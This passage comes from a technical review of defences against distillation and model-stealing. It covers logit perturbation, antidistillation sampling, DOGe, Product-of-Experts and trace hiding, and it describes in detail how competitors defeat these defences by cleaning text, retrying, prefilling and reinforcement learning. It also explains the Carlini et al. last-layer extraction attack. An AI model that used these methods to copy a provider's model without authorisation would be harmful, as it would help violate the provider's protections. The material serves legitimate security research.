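| 0.5 billion parameters | 45.0% | 46.1% | 44.8% |

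The largest and smallest students would have done better by ignoring the defended logits, while the middle one still gained from them. The differences are small, which suggests that a competitor in this position would lose little by dropping the logits.

### Why text-only training is unaffected

If a defence changes the reported probabilities but not the distribution of the released text, any procedure that trains on text alone will produce the same students as before, because its training data still comes from the same distribution.

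Let q(y | x) be the probability that the teacher answers prompt x with response y. Let π be the competitor's rule for choosing its next prompt, which may depend on every prompt and response so far. The probability that the competitor collects a particular transcript D in n calls is a product over those calls:

P(D) = ∏ᵢ π(xᵢ | earlier prompts and responses) × q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The competitor does not read the reported probabilities, so they cannot affect π, and we assume the defence does not change q. Every possible transcript is therefore exactly as likely with the defence as without it.

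The competitor produces the student by running its training procedure on D, possibly with some random numbers of its own. The defence doesn't change the procedure or the distribution of D, so the distribution of students stays the same. Their average accuracy and their chance of passing a given test are therefore unchanged, although individual training runs can still differ by chance.

The argument covers ordinary fine-tuning, where, as derived earlier, sampled text moves a student towards the teacher's probabilities on average. It also covers training against a discriminator, filtering out wrong answers, and methods that nobody has invented yet. It applies to purchased transcripts too, provided that the original users did not use the scores to choose their prompts. Making the scores more misleading does not weaken the argument. However, it assumes that the competitor can make as many calls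 as before, and it does not show that the student will perform well.

In the example, the true probabilities for "closed", "open" and "empty" were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the provider reported 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the provider still samples from the true probabilities, 1,000 responses that reach this point will contain about 700 instances of "closed", 200 of "open" and 100 of "empty". A student trained on the reported probabilities learns to give "empty" four times its true probability, while a student trained only on the text is unaffected by the error.

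### Whether the released text changes

The proof depends on the text staying the same, so the important detail is which probabilities the provider uses to pick words.

| What the provider does | Words after "The shop was" | Effect on a text-only student |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), reports (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | "closed" 70%, "open" 20%, "empty" 10% | None |
| Decodes greedily from (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | Always "closed", as before | None |
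| Samples from (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | "closed" 50%, "open" 10%, "empty" 40% | Learns the altered distribution |

When a defence changes only the reported probabilities, customers get the same text as before. It harms only customers who use those probabilities, which are now wrong.

Greedy decoding gives the same result if the defence always preserves the top choice. Both sets of probabilities lead to "closed", so the next step starts from the same text, and the same holds at every later step. The whole response is therefore identical. A classifier's entire response is a single label, so *ADS-C* is an example of this case. Ullah and Khojasteh checked the top answers to all 50,000 queries in each of two training sets and found that the defence changed none of them. A student trained on those labels reached 47.0% on CIFAR-100. That was 17 points above a student trained on the defended scores, and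 just below the 47.3% reached by one trained on the undefended teacher's full probabilities.

Reverse Sigmoid almost always preserves the top answer on most tasks. On CIFAR-10, however, the defended teacher gave the same top answer as the original on only 85% of images, although its accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%.

A guarantee about the top choice is much less useful to the provider of a current chat model, because customers usually receive sampled words. If the provider samples from the altered probabilities, "empty" appears in 40% of responses even though "closed" is still the top choice.

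In that third case, the defence does affect a text-only student because it changes the text, but it also affects everyone else who uses the model. If the shop really is closed, customers who used to get the correct answer 70% of the time now get it 50% of the time, and the competitor's student learns from the same worse answers. Antidistillation sampling and DOGe, another defence for language models, are designed with this tradeoff. They edit the teacher's logits to change the text it writes, and they affect the student through that text.

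Ullah and Khojasteh compared how much accuracy the teacher and student lost under a version of *ADS-C* that enforces its guarantee on only 90% of inputs and lets the top answer change on the rest. On CIFAR-100, the teacher lost 6.4 points and a label-only student lost 8.5, falling to 38.5%. With the guarantee on only 30% of inputs, the student lost about 0.8 points for each point the teacher lost. They point out that a provider could make the student lose one point for each point the teacher loses by deploying a worse model. The 90% version does slightly better than that, and the 30% version does worse.

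Fang and colleagues' defence also belongs to the third case when the provider generates its text from the transformed logits, as they did when testing the teacher. The wording changed even with greedy decoding. In one example, about birds in six trees, the original teacher multiplies the number of trees by the birds in each, while the defended teacher goes through the trees one by one, and both get 32. The defended solution is clear and correct, so it would probably work well as training text. But Fang and colleagues did not train any student on the defended teacher's text alone, so how much the defence protects against text-only training is unknown. If the provider used the transformed logits only for reporting, the defence would give no protection against such training.

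Whether a defence applies to text-only training depends on how it is meant to harm the student, not on where it acts inside the model. A nasty teacher has altered parameters, Fang and colleagues' matrix edits the logits, and Reverse Sigmoid adds a step after the softmax, but all three rely on the student training on the scores. Antidistillation sampling also edits the logits, yet it targets students that train only on text.

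### Copying classifiers from labels alone

Several groups have measured how well a student learns when it gets only the teacher's top class. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) trained a student without access to the teacher's training images. A generator network produced images, the teacher labelled them, and the student trained on the labelled images. To make the images look roughly like photographs, they guided the generator with either simple synthetic shapes or pictures of unrelated objects. The teacher was 95.6% accurate on CIFAR-10.

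| Images that guided the generator | Student with labels only | Student with full probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 84.5% | 91.2% |
| Photographs from 10 unrelated classes | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Photographs from 40 unrelated classes | 92.1% | 94.0% |

On CIFAR-10, students trained only on labels scored 2 to 7 points lower than students trained on probabilities. Part of that gap may be due to the number of queries, because the label-only students had 8 million and the others had 20 million. On CIFAR-100, where the teacher scored 78.5%, a label-only student reached 72.8% with the help of real photographs but only 43.6% with synthetic shapes. Having suitable inputs made a much larger difference there than having probabilities did on CIFAR-10. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that defences such as Reverse Sigmoid and prediction poisoning fail when the copier uses only labels.

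The one of these experiments closest to language models is by He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*. They copied text classifiers built on BERT, a freely available language model, using one query for each example in the teacher's training set. The smallest of these attacks would have cost about $7 at Google's prices at the time.

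| Task | Teacher | Student with probabilities | Student with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 85.5% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| News topics | 94.5% | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Blog topics | 97.1% | 88.2% | 85.6% |

Hard labels weakened copying on every task, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. He and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the reported probabilities. At the strongest setting, the blog teacher's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 62.2%, but a student trained on its noisy answers still reached 81.8%. The student was more accurate than its defended teacher on all four tasks. He and colleagues conjecture that the student could still learn from the noisy answers. This is probably because the random errors vary from input to input, so a student partly averages them out, while customers get the full error on each answer.

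Other tests found smaller and larger gaps. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of student on CIFAR-10 teachers with various ownership watermarks, and the label-only students were 1.6 to 10.8 points less accurate. The *ADS-C* experiments showed almost no gap, which Ullah and Khojasteh attribute to the teachers' overconfidence. Their CIFAR-10 teacher typically gave its top class a probability above 0.99999, so its soft labels were almost hard labels. When they softened the CIFAR-100 teacher's probabilities with a temperature of 4, without adding a defence, students improved by 4.7 points.

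Replacing probabilities with labels therefore tends to make copies of a classifier somewhat worse, or to increase the number of queries they need, but it rarely prevents copying. The sizes of these effects do not carry over to language models. A classifier returns the same top class however often the copier repeats an input, whereas a language model that samples its words also reveals its second and third choices over many responses, so its text is more informative about the hidden probabilities than a classifier's labels are. But a language model also spreads its probability over far more options, so each word leaves more of the distribution unseen.

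### What hiding the logits does buy

Logits can reveal parts of the model, which is a good reason to hide them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through ordinary API access for less than $20.

The attack exploits the way a language model computes its logits. In the last step, the network multiplies an internal vector of h numbers by a matrix W with one row for each token. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so only a small fraction of the logits are independent. With h = 2 and three tokens, for example, every set of logits lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who collects three sets will find that the third is a combination of the first two, and so learn that h is 2. For a real model, the number of independent sets likewise stops growing at h. These sets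 also determine W, except for a change of coordinates inside the network that does not affect the outputs.

Carlini and colleagues found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also recovered the exact value for gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that extracting its whole final matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. Unlike distillation, this attack yields exact parameters, but only for the last layer, which is not enough to run the model. Withholding logits is an effective obstacle to it, because the attack needs precise values and a sampled word gives only rough statistical evidence of them. Libon and colleagues cite the risk of this kind of extraction as the reason many providers restricted token probabilities.

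Hiding probabilities also makes a copy less faithful, and so less useful for practising attacks on the original model. He et al. altered texts until they fooled the copy, then tried them on the original. For a news classifier, 47.5% of these texts also fooled the original when the copy was trained with probabilities, compared with 33.0% when it was trained with labels only. On Yelp reviews, the share fell from 35.5% to 21.6%. These drops are much larger than the loss of accuracy in the same experiments, so returning only labels helps a provider worried about such attacks more than one worried about a commercial rival.

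Withholding logits mostly raises a competitor's costs and limits its choice of method, because the competitor needs more text and has to replace standard on-policy distillation with a text-only substitute.

Fang and colleagues argue that defenders of language models have neglected logits. They say earlier defences dealt only with text, while logits carry much richer information and researchers keep finding better ways to use it. Their concern is reasonable for a provider that still sells probabilities, as OpenAI does on some models, because a student model could train on them directly.

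Even there, customers who ask for probabilities usually want to know how sure the model is, and these defences work by making that information wrong. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that this harms applications that use the full distribution, although they expect most customers of a classifier to read only the label. Withholding the scores protects them more completely, without misleading customers. Once a provider does that, a defence that acts on the model's logits can alter only the text.

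## Changing the teacher's word choice to make its text harder to learn from

A model can word the same response in many ways. A solution to a word problem, for example, can open with "First", "So" or "We know that" and reach the same answer. Some wordings may teach a student less than others, and in a text-altering defence the provider tries to steer the teacher towards those wordings while keeping its answers correct.

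Which wordings are hardest to learn from depends on the student model, and the provider has never seen that model. Antidistillation sampling, DOGe and Product-of-Experts therefore all use a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the unknown one, though each uses it differently.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, start from the effect of a single training step. Let θ be the proxy student's parameters and ℓ(θ) its loss on the skill the provider wants to protect, such as its cross-entropy on a large set of solved mathematics problems. If the proxy trains on one more token x, its parameters become

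θ⁺ = θ + η ∇log p(x; θ)

where p(x; θ) is the probability the proxy gives to x after the text so far, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and η is a small step size. The harm done by x is the change in loss, ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ). If it is positive, training on x makes the proxy worse at mathematics.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, computing this directly would take 100,000 training steps, and as many passes through the problem set, for every token the teacher writes. But for a very small step, the change in loss divided by η is the inner product of two gradients:

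Δ(x) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(x; θ)

An inner product is the same in either order. So Δ(x) also measures how fast the log-probability of x rises when the parameters move in the direction ∇ℓ(θ), which is the direction that makes the proxy worse at mathematics fastest. The provider can estimate it by comparing two copies of the proxy, one of them slightly damaged:

Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε, with g = ∇ℓ(θ)

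It computes g once, in advance. Each new token then takes one run of each copy, which gives the estimate for the whole vocabulary. The harmful tokens are those that get a higher probability from the damaged copy than from the healthy one.

The teacher then samples each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log q(x) / τ + λ Δ̂(x))

where q is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the text so far is "First, add the", and τ is 1.

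| Next word | Teacher's probability | Estimated harm | Probability at λ = 0.3 | At λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prices | 0.60 | −1 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| costs | 0.30 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| fibre | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

At the milder setting the teacher usually writes something sensible. At the stronger one it writes "fibre" almost half the time.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and two 3-billion-parameter models, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. They compared it with raising the teacher's temperature, which also produces worse training text. When they raised the temperature, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student did worse than it had before distillation. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still scored 70% at that point. The student came from a different model family than the proxy, so the harm carried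 over to at least one architecture that the defence did not use.

The sample traces also show what a customer would have to read. When the teacher was 82% accurate, a solution about a girl called Betty saving for a wallet read normally, apart from a subtraction error and a stray reference to "Stingy Betty". At 71%, a trace about the price of paintings repeated the word "fiber" and included a claim that the model could only handle requests in a computer protocol, before giving the correct solution. At 28%, the example was mostly garbled text in several languages.

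The paintings example counts as a success when only accuracy is measured, because the final answer was right. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that tests of such defences should also measure how fluent and usable the traces are.

### DOGe

Li and colleagues avoid running a proxy for every response by building the defence into the teacher. DOGe, short for Defensive Output Generation, retrains the network's final layer, which turns its internal vector into logits, and freezes everything else. For each token, training minimises

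H(y, P) − λ m KL(P‖P_proxy)

Here y is the correct next token, P is the teacher's probability vector and P_proxy is the proxy student's. The first term keeps the teacher accurate. The second rewards it for differing from the proxy. The mask m is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for tokens of the final answer, so the second term acts only on the reasoning. (Li and colleagues' printed formula adds the second term, which would pull the teacher towards the proxy, but their text makes clear that they maximise the divergence.)

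The retraining took only 100 steps, and the defended teacher runs at its normal speed. The changed layer produces every logit, so even greedy decoding yields altered text. The table gives the percentage-point changes in accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher that Li and colleagues defended using school mathematics problems. ARC and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense.

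| Test | Defended teacher | Llama student (1 billion parameters) | Gemma student (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH (harder problems) | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the students lost between 8 and 23 points. They also did worse on subjects that the defensive training had not covered, which suggests that DOGe changes how the teacher writes in general.

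It is unclear what the students' losses are measured against. Li and colleagues define the "original" student as one distilled from the undefended teacher in their methods section, but as the unmodified pre-trained model in the caption to the chart of these results. Suppose a student scores 40% before training, 55% after learning from the undefended teacher and 45% after learning from the defended one. It has lost 10 points by the first definition and gained 5 by the second.

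If the baseline is the student distilled from the undefended teacher, the losses measure the effect of DOGe, but the competitor may still have ended up with a better model than it started with. If the baseline is the student before distillation, the defended text made the student worse, and a competitor that tests its model would notice and go back to the original. But then the chart has no comparison with ordinary distillation, and part of the loss might not be due to the defence, because a model with 1 billion parameters might also have got worse from training on the undefended teacher's long traces.

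Li and colleagues also give a theorem that students of the defended teacher perform significantly worse. The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it assumes that the proxies represent the students a competitor might use, so that pushing the teacher's reasoning away from the proxies also makes that reasoning hard for those students to learn from.

Another problem with the argument behind the theorem is that it assumes students learn well from text sampled from the proxy's own distribution. A student with the same probabilities as the proxy would, on average, learn nothing from that text, because its average gradient would be zero. A good teacher is useful because it differs from its student, so divergence from the proxy can mean better reasoning as easily as worse. Only the experiments provide evidence that DOGe's kind of divergence is harmful.

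The defence is also hard to tune. At a third of the default λ it gave only modest protection, and at about three times the default both teacher and student scored near zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good λ takes an extensive search.

Li and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the defended reasoning sounded natural, and it rated between 19% and 31% of the traces unnatural, depending on the test. These figures are doubtful because each test reportedly used 30 traces, which cannot produce a rate of 19% or 31%. There is also no rate for the undefended teacher to compare them with. In the example that Li and colleagues call typical, the reasoning stays coherent but fills up with doubts and redundant checks, which a customer charged by the token would also pay for.

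### A game between the teacher and an adaptive student

Savani and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested their defences on passive students, which train on all the text as they receive it. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) model a student that responds to the defence.

Let v(x, y) be the value of a prompt x and response y as training material. The undefended teacher writes responses with distribution q. The provider releases a different distribution, r, and the student trains as if responses came from a third, s, by giving some of the collected responses more weight than others. The provider wants the student's training material to be worth as little as possible, and the student wants it to be worth as much as possible:

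min over r, max over s, of the average of v(x, y) for responses y drawn from s

subject to KL(r‖q) ≤ ε and KL(s‖r) ≤ ρ, both averaged over prompts

The fidelity budget ε limits how far the provider may move from the original teacher, as a rough guarantee of quality for customers. The adaptation budget ρ limits how selective the student may be. The student is passive at ρ = 0, and at any ρ it can only reweight responses that the teacher could have released.

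Allouah and colleagues show that each side's best response has a simple form when the other side's choice is fixed:

s(y | x) ∝ r(y | x) exp(η v(x, y))

r(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) exp(−λ v(x, y))

The two budgets determine η and λ. Suppose a student has three responses to a prompt, worth 4, 0 and −4, and η is 0.5. The student gives them 87%, 12% and 2% of the weight, while a passive student gives each a third.

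The provider multiplies the probability of a response with value v by exp(−λv), which makes useful responses rarer, and the student multiplies that response's weight in training by exp(ηv). If both estimate value the same way and η equals λ, the factors cancel, and the student is in effect training on the original teacher's distribution. The student is still worse off than if it had sampled from the original teacher, because the most useful responses are scarce in its collection and a few of them get most of the training weight. A real student's estimates of value will also differ from the provider's, so the factors won't cancel exactly.

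If v measures how much a training step on the response would reduce the proxy's loss, Savani and colleagues' antidistillation sampling approximates the formula for r token by token. But that formula is optimal only against a passive student. Allouah and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of strategies exists for the full game, in which the provider anticipates the reweighting, but neither defence they compare in their main experiments solves for that pair.

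### Product-of-Experts

Allouah and colleagues' own defence, Product-of-Experts, uses a cheaper measure of value:

v(x, y) = log q(y | x) − log p(y | x)

where p is the proxy student's probability. A response has a high value if the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy does, since it probably contains something the proxy has not learned. Substituting this into the formula for r, and writing γ for the strength, gives

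r(y | x) ∝ q(y | x)^(1−γ) × p(y | x)^γ

The defended teacher is thus a blend of the teacher and the proxy. The exact rule defines a distribution over whole responses, which nobody can sample from directly, so Allouah and colleagues blend the two models' probabilities at each token. This requires running the proxy once per token, without computing gradients.

Suppose the text so far is "7 × 8 =", and γ is 0.65, their setting for GSM8K.

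| Next token | Teacher | Proxy | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 54 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 63 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Product-of-Experts moves the teacher's word choices towards the proxy's, whereas DOGe moves them away. Both can weaken a student, because a student learns less from text that is strange or that contains little it hasn't already learned. Blending in the proxy protects the teacher's knowledge by withholding some of it from everyone, so customers get more wrong answers where the teacher is right and the proxy is uncertain. At γ = 1, they would be paying for the proxy's output instead of the teacher's.

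### Results with passive and adaptive students

Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher, proxy and student models as Savani and colleagues. Their adaptive student adapted only by giving more weight to the responses it estimated to be most useful, without making extra calls or rewriting any text. The table gives accuracy, with generation time relative to the undefended teacher.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
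|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | about 57% | 57% | 1 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64 |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85 |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33 |

Reweighting did not help students of the undefended teacher, so its benefit with defended text comes from undoing the defence. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 5 points and a passive student's by 23, but an adaptive student's by only 5. A provider can get the same one-for-one exchange by deploying a worse model, as Ullah and Khojasteh pointed out about classifiers. Deploying a worse model also would not triple the time needed to generate a response.

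The trade-off was better on MATH, where antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by less than one point and the adaptive student's by almost two. But the students' scores have standard errors of about a point, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. The size of Product-of-Experts' small lead over antidistillation sampling against adaptive students is also uncertain, though Product-of-Experts' lower running cost is much clearer.

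Product-of-Experts also produced more readable traces than antidistillation sampling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored how well a reader could check each step, from 1 to 5, and gave Product-of-Experts more high scores on both tests. A human who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their source mostly agreed with Claude. In one example, about empty seats on an aeroplane, Product-of-Experts gave a tidy four-step solution, while antidistillation sampling repeated the word "raid" and restated the question.

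The choice of proxy affects the accuracy of the answers customers get, as well as how well students learn from them. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion one from the same family without changing λ, antidistillation sampling reduced the teacher's accuracy to 21%. After they lowered λ, the teacher's accuracy recovered to 82%, and an adaptive student again scored 52%.

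### Cleaning the text and calling again

Libon and colleagues used antidistillation sampling as a case study for their threat model, which covers query budget, data budget and interface. They used the same models and 5,231 GSM8K problems, and focused on settings that kept the teacher at least 70% accurate. At the strongest of these settings, the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20% and a passive student's by about 40%, leaving the student less accurate than before distillation.

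They first gave the competitor one call per problem and let it clean the responses on its own computers. The altered text often gets stuck in a loop, because a word that has already appeared several times becomes more and more likely to appear again. Deleting the repeated passages alone raised the student above its undistilled score at every setting in the range. When another language model also marked stray tokens for deletion, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher did. Allouah and colleagues found the same one-for-one loss in accuracy on GSM8K with a different method.

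Other kinds of cleaning worked less well. Discarding responses with wrong final answers helped only slightly, so most of the harm seems to come from the wording. Allouah and colleagues found that discarding every response with a long repetition or an unexpected script raised the score of a passive student trained on text from antidistillation sampling by only 2.6 points. Removing the damaged passages and keeping the rest appears to work much better than discarding whole responses.

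Libon and colleagues then let the competitor ask again when an answer was wrong. Retrying made little difference when the total number of calls was limited to one per problem, since each retry meant leaving another problem out. With twice as many calls as problems, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three mildest settings, but stronger settings took more calls.

The last change was to the interface, which now let the competitor supply the first word of each response. This added about 5 points at every budget, and with the larger budgets the student recovered almost fully across the whole range. It helped because antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's preferred token mainly where the teacher is undecided. Suppose the defence multiplies a less likely token's odds against the favourite by 1.65. That is enough to make it the new favourite if the teacher gave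 the two tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45, but not if it gave them 0.05 and 0.90. Libon and colleagues found that a fixed opening word made the teacher more certain at later positions, so the defence changed its preferred token less often.

### The matched-utility budget

Any fixed number of calls is somewhat arbitrary, so Libon and colleagues propose deriving it from the harm that the defence does to legitimate users. If the defended teacher makes more mistakes, a user who needs a correct answer has to ask more often. A provider can hardly assume that a competitor will ask less often than that. The matched-utility budget is therefore

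Q = D × the average number of calls a legitimate user needs for a correct answer

where Q is the query budget and D is the number of distinct prompts. If the teacher solved every problem 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, a user would need 1/0.7 or about 1.43 calls, and a competitor with 5,231 problems would get about 7,470.

A stronger defence makes more answers wrong, so users need more retries and the competitor's retry budget grows. At the stronger settings in the usable range, this budget let the student recover almost completely. Libon and colleagues estimated these results by interpolating between budgets they had tested. They counted only problems that the teacher solved within 16 attempts, which were more than 90% of the total, so the true budget would be larger. The same kind of retrying hardly helped the student when the teacher was an ordinary model at a raised temperature,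 which indicates that the retries were mainly undoing the defence.

The budget is a sensible minimum for tests with checkable answers. It fits other uses less well, because a user can retry only after noticing that an answer is wrong. Someone who asks for legal or medical information often can't tell, so the defence can leave them believing a wrong answer. The budget also fixes only the ratio of calls to prompts. A provider could still limit the total, since few ordinary customers need solutions to thousands of mathematics problems.

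### Training that continues after distillation

All of these tests measure the student right after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a serious competitor would probably go on to reinforcement learning. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on text that a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher generated with antidistillation sampling at three strengths. These cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level.

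Right after distillation, the students of the defended teacher did worse than the student of the undefended one. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up, and they did better than a student that had reinforcement learning alone, so they had still learned something useful from the defended text. The harm from the strongest setting lasted, but Javaheri and colleagues attribute that to the student having a very bad teacher. They think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

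Their explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes those occasional successes reliable. If a defence makes the student less consistent but leaves the correct methods in the text, later reinforcement learning could repair most of the damage. That training requires problems whose answers a computer can check.

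### Small models and school mathematics

Both antidistillation sampling and Product-of-Experts reduced accuracy somewhat even for adaptive students, and the losses were large when a competitor simply trained on whatever it collected. Defenders may also find changes that are harder to remove. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs, failed to remove a defence that corrupts the style of the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of each trace, to keep the rest coherent and make the defence harder to notice and therefore to remove.

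But these experiments were smaller and narrower than a commercial dispute would be. The defended teachers had at most 8 billion parameters and the students at most 3 billion, and apart from DOGe's multiple-choice tests, the main results all concern mathematics. It is hard to say whether the results overstate or understate how well the defences would work in such a dispute. A competitor with a strong model of its own would have better tools for recognising corrupted text, and its student would be less like a small proxy. But mathematics suits the competitor unusually well because its answers are easy to check, and cleaning and retrying might recover much less from essays or business advice.

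The provider has trouble with essays too, because it can't easily measure how much it has damaged them. With school mathematics, it can at least see when the teacher has become less accurate.

These methods were also designed for a teacher that releases its full reasoning, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return at most a summary. The mismatch is clearest for DOGe, whose mask is designed to leave the final answer alone. On a service that hides the reasoning, DOGe would therefore target text that customers never receive.

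## Hiding, summarising and rewriting reasoning traces

Antidistillation sampling, DOGe and Product-of-Experts change a response while the teacher is generating it. A word that disrupts the student's training can therefore also disrupt the teacher's reasoning and give customers a wrong answer. A provider can avoid this by waiting until the teacher has finished, then removing the reasoning trace, replacing it with a summary, or having another model rewrite it before release. In principle, this leaves the teacher's final answer unchanged.

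### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

Suppose a school needs 60 pencils, a shop sells them in boxes of 12 for £3, and the school has a £5 voucher. The school pays £10. A student model trained on only the question and "£10" learns which answer is right but not how to get it, since many other calculations also give 10. If the training data also includes 60 ÷ 12 = 5, 5 × 3 = 15 and 15 − 5 = 10, the student learns three easy steps that it can reuse in other problems.

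Write x for the prompt, r for the reasoning and a for the answer. Fine-tuning on a full response raises

log p(r, a | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(a | x, r)

The first term trains the student to reason like the teacher, and the second trains it to draw the answer from the reasoning. If the provider withholds r, ordinary fine-tuning can only raise log p(a | x), which trains the student to answer immediately. This can hurt the student's performance, because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so skipping the working leaves it less computation for solving the problem.

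In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) measured how much the working matters. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student solved 57.7% of the GSM8K school maths problems after training on full responses, but only 5.2% after training on the final answers alone. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, the figures were 74.9% and 6.1%. The low scores suggest that the students trained on final answers alone had learned to guess without working anything out.

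The companies accused of copying also seem to value reasoning traces. Anthropic says Moonshot shifted later in its campaign to a more targeted effort to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. OpenAI says one reason for such efforts is that hidden reasoning can contain information the model leaves out of its final answer.

Many customers don't need to see the reasoning. A school buying pencils wants to know that they cost £10, and a programmer may only want code that runs. A provider can therefore hide some of what a student model needs and still give these customers what they pay for. But some customers want the working itself, like the researcher in Javaheri and colleagues' example who asks for a proof. Leaving out steps would make the proof less useful for training a rival model, but also less useful to the researcher.

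### Removing the reasoning

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared removing the reasoning trace with several other ways of altering a finished response. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions and solve problems. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts once each: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang then applied each defence to the same stored responses and trained a separate student on each altered set, without cleaning the data first.

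The nine defended versions were:

- paraphrases by another model, at three strengths;
- plausible wrong answers in place of 5%, 15% or 30% of the responses;
- responses with the reasoning removed, leaving a bare answer to a mathematics problem or code without its explanatory comments;
- responses cut off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and on HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that a language model scores from 1 to 10. The last column shows the teacher's accuracy with the defence in place, calculated from the relative losses Jiang reports.

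| Defence | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78% |
| Mild paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 78% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 78% |
| Strong paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 75% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 68% |
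| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 13% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 75% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that clearly hurt the student's mathematics. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about two points, and most of the other differences in that column could be chance. The strongest paraphrase even gave the highest score.

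The wrong answers hurt customers more than the student. With 30% of responses replaced, the teacher solved about 60% of the problems and the student trained on its text solved 66.6%. The student's conversation score did fall steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, but the scores came from the model the student started from, and Jiang acknowledges that it may score related models higher.

No defence had much effect on the student's programming. Jiang suggests that code contains its own reasoning, since a working function shows how to solve the problem even without comments. That is plausible, but the student may also have been able to solve most of the problems already, in which case it would score well whatever the provider did to the text. None of the ten experiments tested the student before training.

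The size of the effect on mathematics is also uncertain. Deleting only the working from a finished response should leave the answer intact and the teacher's score at about 78%. But the score fell to 12.6%, and Jiang does not explain why. The procedure may have deleted or damaged many final answers along with the reasoning. If so, the student trained on many bad answers, and its drop to 31.4% overstates the effect of hiding the reasoning alone. The answer-only results from Ma and colleagues are better evidence that students need the working.

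Jiang's experiment also removed the worked solutions that commercial services usually show to customers. These solutions were the "reasoning" in the experiment because the teacher ran with its separate thinking mode switched off. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide the trace that comes before the response, but the response may still explain how to solve the problem. A student can train on that explanation, so hiding the trace should harm the student less than reducing the whole response to a number.

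Jiang tested only a passive student, and expects that a competitor could recover some of the lost ability by having the student write its own reasoning and checking it against the teacher's answers. Answers alone are also enough for reinforcement learning, as in the DeepScaleR experiment. A provider that removes every trace therefore still supplies answers that a competitor can train on, and these are most valuable for problems with no published solution.

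### Replacing the trace with a summary

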